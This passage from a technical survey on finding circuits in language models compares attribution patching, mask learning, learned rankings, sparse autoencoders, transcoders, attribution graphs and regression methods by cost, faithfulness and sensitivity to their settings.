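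| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | too costly |

GIM even beat exact patching on both Qwen tasks. This is possible because exact patching measures the effect of changing one edge alone, while a faithfulness test changes many edges at once. GIM is meant to estimate an edge's effect when redundant parts change too. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes every redundant part will change, which is not always true.

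GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG on the benchmark's other measure, how closely a circuit matches the full model. The paper suggests that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters only for the performance measure.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting redundancy in attention. The team removed each change in turn on a related task, which was to score the words of the input. For one model and dataset, removing the temperature change lowered a faithfulness score from 0.59 to 0.53, while removing the halving lowered it to 0.09. The temperature change usually had the smallest effect on other models and datasets too. The team chose the temperature of 2 using one model and two datasets, so this setting may also need tuning.

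Contextual decomposition avoids gradients by splitting each activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and the remainder, then carrying both parts forward through the network by fixed rules.

### How estimation errors change the circuit

Each correction has its own cost and introduces its own choices.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Main new choice |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | two forward, one backward | none |
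| EAP-IG | about five forward and five backward | number of steps |
| AtP*, attention correction | EAP's passes, plus less than two forward | whether to apply it |
| AtP*, GradDrop | EAP's passes, plus one backward per layer | whether to apply it |
| RelP | same as EAP | rule for each type of layer |
| GIM | same as EAP | temperature |

All of these methods take far less compute than an exact sweep, but errors in their scores matter more when a threshold is used to select the circuit. Suppose the exact scores of three edges are 0.60, 0.12 and 0.09. A gradient method estimates 0.55 for the first, 0.02 for the second because of saturation, and 0.18 for the third, double its exact score. With a threshold of 0.10, exact patching keeps the first and second edges, while the gradient method keeps the first and third.

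Hanna and colleagues found an extreme case on subject–verb agreement. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the starting vectors to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges, so the clean-up step deleted them. When the team asked for 100 or 200 edges, nothing remained, and the circuits were completely unfaithful until they asked for 1,000. EAP-IG, which scored that edge highly, avoided the problem.

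*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models, from GPT-2 Small to models with seven billion parameters, choose the right number of closing parentheses in a line of code. In preliminary tests, EAP and similar gradient methods did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the team used exact patching instead, which gives more accurate scores. To limit the computation, they tested only attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit, which made the search coarser. The paper gives no faithfulness scores for the gradient methods, so it is hard to tell how badly these failed or whether other settings would have helped.

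Adding prompts reduces the random variation in an edge's average score, but the estimate will stay too low if the edge is saturated on most prompts. Two searches on different prompts can therefore agree and still omit the same important edge. Exact patching of the top-ranked edges would not reveal the omission, so a researcher also has to test some of the edges that the method rejected.

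## Can learned rankings remove the threshold and the tuning?

Gradient methods score each edge separately and need a threshold to turn the scores into a circuit. Mask learning gives every component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its output to keep, and trains all these numbers together until a few components are enough to reproduce the behaviour. Older mask-learning methods replaced the threshold with other settings. In autumn 2026, two research groups introduced methods that learn a ranking of all components, from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size.

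### How mask learning works

The number attached to a component is its mask, and it blends two values:

value passed on = mask × component's own value + (1 − mask) × its corrupted value

A mask of 1 leaves the component intact, and a mask of 0 ablates it completely. The model's weights stay fixed. Training changes only the masks, to minimise

loss = lost behaviour + penalty for size

Lost behaviour is often measured by the KL divergence from the full model. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 0.001 for each edge kept. Removing an edge then lowers the loss only if the divergence rises by less than 0.001, so the penalty acts as a threshold, like tau in ACDC. But ACDC deletes edges permanently, whereas a mask value that has fallen can rise again if its edge becomes important after others are removed.

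An early method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), puts masks on nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts them on edges, which allows much finer circuits but takes more memory. In an ordinary transformer, all the components at a given depth read the same running sum of earlier outputs. With edge masks, each component reads its own mixture of those outputs, so the software has to store every one separately.

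Bhaskar's team timed three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU and circuits that omit 96.6% of the edges. The figures in brackets are the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

| | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours (0.92) | 11.3 hours (0.88) | too slow to run |
| EAP | 21 seconds (3.47) | 43 seconds (3.66) | 3.4 hours (3.78) |
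| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes (0.25) | 49 minutes (0.22) | 51 minutes (0.20) |

Edge Pruning's time barely changes because it always trains for 3,000 steps, with 32 prompts in each. EAP needs about as many passes per prompt, so its slower time on the largest dataset is probably due to how its software batches prompts. Extra prompts did not reduce EAP's divergence, which is consistent with its errors coming from the approximation rather than from noise.

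Edge Pruning also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, for evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With an instruction in the prompt, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. With three solved examples instead of the instruction, it found a circuit of 1,464 edges that was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits share 653 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.35. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours.

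### What takes the threshold's place

Instead of a fixed penalty, Edge Pruning uses a target for the share of edges to remove:

penalty = λ₁ × (target − current share) + λ₂ × (target − current share)²

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ adjust during training to keep pushing the masks toward the target. The target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 steps to give the masks time to adapt. Runs usually end slightly short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set it as high as 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.2 for CodeLlama. Targets above 1 are only training settings, since a circuit can't lose more than 100% of its edges.

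The researcher also has to choose the learning rate, the schedule and a separate target for nodes. The team set the node target between 0.68 and 0.72 for different GPT-2 tasks after a few pilot runs. On a small model compiled to reverse lists, they found it easy to penalise size too little or too much, and fixed the problem by training for longer. The method also still needs a cut-off, because masks can end between 0 and 1 and have to be rounded. The software sets the cut-off to match the average mask, usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

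The circuit also depends on the random seed. Across 12 seeds, circuits for the same task had almost the same size and faithfulness, but the Jaccard index between pairs of circuits ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7.

Repeating the training run for each circuit size adds the most compute. Nine sizes for one CodeLlama task would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice what Bhaskar's team used for their entire project. A gradient method produces all nine circuits from one list of scores.

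### Scoring a method at every size

The circuit track of MIB compares methods without giving any of them a favourable threshold. Mueller and colleagues ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the components. They measure the faithfulness of each circuit, plot it against size, and summarise the curve in two ways:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
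- **CMD** (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Zero is best.

A method whose circuits match the model at every size has a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0. The track has twelve combinations of model and task, from IOI in GPT-2 small to school science questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The official leaderboard uses a private test set whose IOI sentences contain names that are not in the public data. The EAP-IG and GIM scores in the previous section are CPR scores.

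One flaw of CPR is that it rewards overshoot (faithfulness above 1), so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference scores higher than one that matches the model. CMD penalises overshoot.

Both measures also mostly reflect large circuits, because they compute the area on a linear scale even though most of the ten sizes are small. Circuits with more than half of the components account for half of the area, and those with less than 2% account for only 2% of it. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 only because faithfulness must rise from 0 to 1 between the two largest sizes.

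Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour even with its smallest circuits. The second recovers nothing until it includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second still has the higher CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and a slightly better CMD. When they average over circuit size on a logarithmic scale and cap faithfulness at 1, the first scores higher, 0.76 against 0.59.

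### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one ranking for all sizes at once. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
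2. Draw a pair of clean and corrupted prompts.
3. Compute each component's mask as sigmoid(score + c), where c is the same for all components and makes the masks add up to k.
4. Run the model with these masks and measure the loss.
5. Use the gradient of the loss to update the scores.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their masks for three values of k are:

| | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
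|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| k = 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| k = 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Every row adds up to k, the order never changes, and each mask grows as k does. The method needs no size penalty, because k already fixes how much the model may keep. After training, the researcher sorts the components by score and takes as many as needed.

Arora's team prove that, with the simplest optimiser, the first update gives on average a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates differ because the method measures each gradient while other components are partly ablated, as they are in a faithfulness test. Without learning, the method averaged a CPR of 1.33 for node circuits on MIB's validation data, about the same as integrated gradients with ten steps. The full method averaged 2.06.

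It also takes much less compute than repeating older mask-learning methods at many circuit sizes. For circuits of nodes, it needs one run of 500 steps, while the older methods needed six to nine runs of 3,000 steps each, or roughly 50 times as much compute. The repeated runs still had lower CPR on average.

On the official leaderboard, the version for edges had an average score of 5.6 in September 2026, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score this high means the circuits are far from matching the model. An average faithfulness of 5.6 is 4.6 above the ideal of 1, so the average CMD can't be lower than about 4.6. This happens because Arora and colleagues train the method to maximise the logit difference, which rewards dropping components that oppose the right answer even after the circuit matches the model.

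They acknowledge both flaws of CPR and add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. CPR and compactness rank the methods differently on edges.

| Method (edges, validation data) | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, trained at one size | 2.53 | 0.56 |
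| Matryoshka Attribution, uniform k | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, log-uniform k | 6.29 | 0.92 |

On this evidence, EAP-IG is at least as good for a researcher who wants a small circuit that gets the answers right, although its CPR is less than a quarter as high.

### The settings that remain

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the method draws k. Under the uniform rule, all sizes are equally likely, so only about 50 of 5,000 training steps involve circuits with less than 1% of the edges. The log-uniform rule favours small sizes, and in GPT-2 small more than half of the steps would involve such circuits. The choice of rule therefore builds a preference about circuit size into the training, even though the method uses no threshold.

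The learning rate needs tuning as well, although a wide range of values works for circuits of nodes. For finer units such as neurons, so does epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the optimiser that the team used. In the first step, Adam moves each score in proportion to

gradient / (size of gradient + epsilon)

If two components have gradients of 0.001 and 0.0001, their scores move by almost exactly the same amount at the usual epsilon of 0.00000001, so the tenfold difference in their effects is lost. With an epsilon of 0.01, the first score moves about nine times as far as the second. The method did worse on neurons than a simpler optimiser at the usual epsilon, but raising it to 0.01 closed the gap.

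The choice of mask can also ruin a result. When Arora's team replaced the soft masks with all-or-nothing ones, using log-uniform sizes, the CPR for IOI in Qwen-2.5 fell from 1.54 to 0.25, no better than a random ranking. Most other combinations of task and model hardly changed.

The researcher still chooses the loss, the prompts and the corruption, as with every other method. These choices define the question, so no training procedure could remove them. For example, replacing the logit difference with KL divergence would select for circuits that match the model instead of circuits that do well on the task.

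### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan's team developed a different learned ranking, JuntaLearner, for models in which components compensate for one another. Matryoshka Attribution ablates everything outside the circuit, but JuntaLearner patches the candidate circuit itself and looks for the sets of attention heads that do the most damage:

1. Draw several sets of heads, all of the same size. Heads with high scores are more likely to enter a set, but random noise gives the others a chance.
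2. Patch corrupted values into each set. If desired, also pin some of the heads downstream, as in the team's experiment with backup heads. They call the pinned heads witnesses.
3. Measure how much the logit difference falls, and adjust the scores to favour the more damaging sets.
4. Move to smaller sets once the leading heads stop changing, or after a fixed number of steps.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the default set sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets can include a head together with its backups, so patching them can reveal effects that patching a single head would miss. Smaller sets then help identify which heads in a damaging set matter. Shrinking the sets gave better results than testing one head at a time on all of the team's measures, for all three models.

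JuntaLearner ranks heads by adding up the gradients recorded during training, rather than by their final scores, because the Adam optimizer removes most of the information about the size of each effect from those scores. It rescales each step and limits how much one step can contribute, so that a head does not rank highly just because it once shared a set with an important one. The paper describes these corrections as engineering choices that its theory does not dictate.

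The number of training steps does not depend on the number of heads, so the method becomes faster relative to exact patching as models grow. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

### The winner depends on the measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in the three models. Besides faithfulness, they report *kill*, the share of the behaviour that disappears when they patch the circuit, and *net*, which is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. They average all three measures over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, with values capped at 1.

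| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner is about as good as exact patching, and its main advantage is speed on large models. On GPT-2 small, even EAP was within a few hundredths of both on nearly every task. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner beat all the gradient methods on each measure. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but on three its net score was negative, meaning its circuits damaged other tasks more than the intended one. The highest net scores on that model all came from runs with witnesses,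 which the default configuration does not use.

Matryoshka Attribution had better faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, while JuntaLearner's default did better on kill in 12 and on net in 13. This matches their training, since Matryoshka Attribution is trained to preserve the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated, which faithfulness measures, and JuntaLearner is trained to destroy the behaviour, which kill measures.

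On MIB's public test data, which method ranked as more faithful also depended on the choice of summary. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, and also did better on the capped logarithmic average. JuntaLearner was far closer to the model's own behaviour. Summed over the twelve combinations, its 1 − CMD was 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution.

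These comparisons are not neutral. Vaidyanathan's team introduced kill, net and the logarithmic average alongside their own method, just as Arora's team introduced compactness. They also tried 572 configurations of their own method on the five tasks, but ran Matryoshka Attribution with the settings its developers had published for MIB. On MIB, though, they used a single untuned run for each combination.

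Tuning for each task added only 0.02 to JuntaLearner's faithfulness and kill, and 0.06 to net. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best configuration using the same score they report. A researcher can therefore get most of the benefit from the defaults, but these differ between the three models, and a new model would need its own.

### New methods bring new settings

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, posted in September 2026, combine the search for a circuit with an interpretation of its parts. Their method gives each head or neuron three trainable numbers: the probability that it is unimportant, that it mostly passes information on, or that it transforms it. Training alternates between finding important nodes and classifying them, after a warm-up that only finds them. This adds at least three settings:

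- how many classification steps follow each discovery step;
- how to weigh matching the full model against giving the right answer;
- how long the warm-up lasts.

The number of classification steps, the warm-up and the weight given to matching the model all had large effects. To test an IOI circuit in GPT-2, the team ablated its nodes and measured how far accuracy fell. The drop was 71% with two classification steps and about 96% with six. Leaving out the warm-up reduced it to 67%. The best weight for matching the model was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and results were much worse at 1, which gives no weight to the right answer.

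The best values also differed between models and tasks. For GPT-2, the team used a weight of 0.75 on IOI and 0.25 on a task about acronyms, and for Llama-3.2-1B they used the reverse. The learning rate and the penalty for size also varied.

One training run on the acronym task in Qwen3-1.7B took 16 minutes, compared with 47 hours for exact patching, but searching for good settings uses up some of that saving. Untuned settings can also make comparisons misleading. In the same study, a version of Edge Pruning for nodes caused no drop in accuracy in any of the six combinations, the same result as choosing nodes at random. Edge Pruning does not train for this test, but such a poor result may also mean that it needed different settings.

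### Someone still has to choose a size

Learned rankings remove the threshold from the search and let researchers compare methods without one, but they still require tuning. Anyone who wants a single circuit also still has to cut the ranked list somewhere, and the result is just as sensitive to noise near the cut.

Overshoot makes that choice harder. Suppose a ranking has a faithfulness of 0.5 with 1% of the edges, 1.0 with 2%, 4.0 with 20% and 1.0 with all of them (the numbers are invented). The highest-scoring circuit would be the one with 20% of the edges, which resembles the model least. Choosing the smallest circuit that reaches 85% would give the 2% circuit, which is sensible here, but the 85% cutoff is the same kind of convention as before.

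A single ranking can give the best circuit at every size only if the best small circuit lies inside the best large one. Arora and colleagues tested this with two older mask-learning methods, which train each size separately and so could have found unrelated circuits. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones for one method, and 90% for the other. The lowest figure was 80%, for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Treating the circuits as nested is therefore a reasonable approximation, but for some tasks a single ranking can exclude the best circuit of a given size.

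## Does using learned features as units reduce the cost or the sensitivity?

A ranking of heads and edges shows which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, but not what each part does. Circuits built from heads and neurons are hard to read because these units often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Some researchers therefore describe the model's activations in terms of learned features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. Features are easier to name, but there are far more of them than heads, and the researcher has to train an extra network to find them.

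### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

activation = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength, so a larger penalty leaves fewer features active.

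An SAE describes what an MLP wrote to the residual stream, but not how the MLP computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing a feature back through an MLP can produce an unmanageably large circuit. They replace the MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer of features. A researcher can then trace one feature directly to the next.

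### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined SAEs with the gradient methods described earlier. They studied Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, and trained 19 SAEs to cover its starting vectors and the outputs of every attention layer, MLP and whole layer. Together these have about 620,000 features, of which an average token activates about 1,800. The search has four steps:

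1. Split each activation into its features and an error term, and treat both as nodes.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the metric, using integrated gradients with ten steps.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a node threshold, in either direction.
4. Estimate the effects of the edges in the same way, and keep those above an edge threshold.

The thresholds varied between behaviours.

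| Behaviour | Node threshold | Edge threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Simple verb agreement ("The parents…") | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" after words such as "excited" | 0.25 | 0.001 |

For the relative clause, the team chose a fairly high node threshold to limit the number of nodes they had to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and was readable, with some features detecting whether the subject is plural and others carrying that information past the clause. But its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

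Human raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons, giving the most important features for this task an average of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the most important neurons. The features were also useful for editing. The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, and it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 62% to 88.5%.

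The error terms account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can say what they represent. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits, performance fell sharply.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. An attribution graph describes how the model produced one token on one prompt:

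1. Run the prompt, and record which features are active and what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Each failure becomes an error node.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the layer-normalisation factors fixed. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.
3. Run a backward pass from each active feature to calculate these contributions, which become the edges.
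4. Calculate how much each node influences the output through all paths, and prune the graph.

The method calculates influence by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node to add up to 1. If the output receives edges of 3 and −1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A feature that supplies half the input to the node with the 0.75 share has an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 on the output through that node. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains.

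Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges before pruning. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The team calls its choice of thresholds arbitrary and shows the effect of changing the node threshold for one prompt, about an acronym. Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

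| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 makes the graph two and a half times as large. The threshold is easier to interpret than tau in ACDC because it is a unitless share of influence, but the graph's size is just as sensitive to it.

Attribution graphs don't require researchers to choose a corrupted prompt or a replacement value, because they break down the model's activity on a single prompt. However, they show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are inactive when the model recognises a name, and the researchers had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find them.

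Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from the option it attended to, but not how it identified that option as correct. Errors can hide even more of the computation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

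The graph also may not describe the model's own mechanism. Without error correction, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only about 50% of test prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match exactly, but the transcoder-based model and the original can still react differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later.

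### Training once and tracing many times

Most of the computation goes into training the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate what cross-layer transcoders would require for two of Google's open models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

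The larger run, on a model of similar size, would take about 135 times as much computation as the exact edge sweep of Llama-3-8B calculated earlier. For a single circuit, training a dictionary therefore takes far more computation than exact patching. Using a dictionary saves computation only if researchers reuse it for many prompts or if someone else has already trained and published one.

The computation needed to trace a prompt grows with the number of active features, since each needs its own backward pass. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. A 20-token prompt would therefore need about 4,700 backward passes, or as much computation as 9,400 forward passes. That is far less than an exact edge sweep of Llama-3-8B needs, but over 2,000 times as much as EAP needs. For long prompts, the team can limit tracing to the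 most influential features. Even so, they evaluated only 260 prompts because of the computation required.

Other designs need less compute to trace a circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also builds a graph that is linear for a given prompt, but extracts a circuit with one forward and one backward pass.

### Settings that come with a dictionary

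Changing the number of features in a dictionary, its width, changes what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore split one node of a circuit into several. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but in the 18-layer model they predicted the effects of interventions slightly worse.

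The sparsity penalty has no obviously correct value either. One team writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, chose the penalty that gave the most useful features, because training losses are not comparable across penalties. Ameisen's team aimed for a number of active features that had made its graphs readable in early trials.

The graph also depends on the type of dictionary. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged a chain of similar features into one, which simplifies the graph but may hide steps that the model takes.

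Dictionaries start from random values, so training with a different seed can produce a different list of features. To compare circuits from two dictionaries, a researcher first has to decide which features count as the same, which requires another cut-off. Circuits made of heads or neurons don't need this step, because heads and neurons have fixed positions in the model and a researcher can count how many of them two circuits share.

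### A claim of robustness from 2024

O'Neill and Bui (2024) developed an early method that used autoencoders to avoid sensitive settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, they trained a small autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, using only ten examples. Half were ordinary task prompts, and half were corrupted so that no continuation was clearly right. They labelled each head's output on each example with its strongest feature, then looked for heads with labels that appeared only on the ordinary prompts. The process usually took less than 15 seconds and needed no ablation or metric.

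Across 100 autoencoders trained with different widths and penalties, the accuracy with which the method recovered hand-found circuits barely changed on IOI and Docstring, and fell slightly on Greater-Than. This is evidence that the method is robust to those two settings, but only on a narrow set of tasks whose circuits researchers already knew.

The accuracy score also covers every possible threshold, so it can't show how much the choice of threshold matters. The best threshold was similar on IOI and Greater-Than, which is encouraging. But O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold for the circuits they tested further by finding the closest match to the hand-found circuit, which is impossible for a new behaviour that has no such circuit. Results also depended on how they corrupted the examples.

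### Regression instead of intervention

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced in June 2026, needs no interventions or gradients from the model. It records activations on many prompts and predicts each later component from the earlier ones, using a form of linear regression called the lasso:

minimise (prediction error)² + λ × total absolute weight

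The penalty λ pushes most weights to zero, and each remaining weight becomes an edge. The model's own order of computation gives the edge its direction. For neuron activations, the cost is roughly proportional to

prompts × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

where L is the number of places in the model where the researcher records activations, d is the number of values at each, and ε is how far the solution may be from the best one. The cost of EAP-IG depends instead on the size of the model and the length of the prompts. When prompts are much shorter than d, the paper proves that CircuitLasso is cheaper if

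tokens per prompt > L(L − 1) / (24 × S × (2 + f) × √ε)

where S is the number of layers and f is the ratio of an MLP's width to d. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and an f of 4. If a researcher records every attention and MLP output, L is 24, and an ε of 0.0001 gives a minimum of about 32 tokens. An ε of 0.000001 raises it to about 320. These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because the proof counts two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-IG, which needs more than that with five steps.

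The guarantee does not extend to SAE features, which were the main reason for developing the method. The computation needed to connect two layers of features grows with the square of the dictionary's width. GPT-2 small has 768 activation values per layer, but its dictionaries have 32,768 features per layer, so connecting each pair of layers takes about 1,800 times as much computation with features.

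Yin and colleagues tested accuracy on neuron activations in 16 small transformers with known circuits of two to eight edges. Precision is the share of reported edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that are reported. The running times also cover an IOI task.

| Method | Wrong or missing edges per circuit | Precision | Recall | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.08 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 33.7 |
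| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 2.34 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16.3 |

The paper describes this as greater efficiency at equal accuracy. CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and made almost as few errors, but with such small circuits, a method can have a low error count without finding any correct edges. The true circuits have 3.31 edges on average, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.31 errors. CircuitLasso found no correct edges in four of the 16 cases, compared with one for EAP-IG.

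Regression also doesn't show whether one component affects another or the two just occur together. In a circuit for judging whether sentences are grammatical, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". The researchers call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two often appeared in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry". Patching the hunger feature would have tested whether it affects the other one. The regression also leaves out many of the model's components, so two features can appear connected because an omitted component affects both.

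Performance is also little help in choosing the penalty. When the team made it five times stronger in the last step of the grammar circuit, the total weight fell by almost 80%, but test accuracy dropped only from 72.8% to 72.5%.

On the profession classifier, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds in Gemma 2 (9B), compared with 908 for the method by Marks's team, and gave slightly better accuracy. But it only ranked one layer's features by how well they predicted the profession, which the paper acknowledges is equivalent to training a sparse classifier. The experiment shows regression can quickly find features worth removing, but it doesn't test whether regression finds the right connections between layers.

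### The case for neurons

Some researchers now argue that learned dictionaries are unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and uses gradients to trace circuits through them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The audit counted a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values separately. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

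*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a more demanding test, which covered only strong activations, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

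If neurons are good enough units, researchers could skip the thousands of GPU-hours of dictionary training and would not have to choose a width, a sparsity penalty or a training seed. There would be no reconstruction errors, and everyone studying a model would use the same units, which would make circuits easier to compare. Researchers would still need thresholds for nodes and edges, and a cut-off for weak activations. The graphs might also be larger. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so keeping 7.8% of them would leave about 36,000 active per token, compared with a few hundred features in a cross-layer transcoder.

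Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the model's performance on verb agreement, while fewer than 100 feature and error nodes recovered most of it on average. However, their "neurons" included single coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs, whereas Goodfire's claim concerns the hidden units of MLPs. Ameisen's team made a closer comparison in their 18-layer model, where both kinds of transcoder gave clearly better results than strongly active MLP neurons. The team still expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

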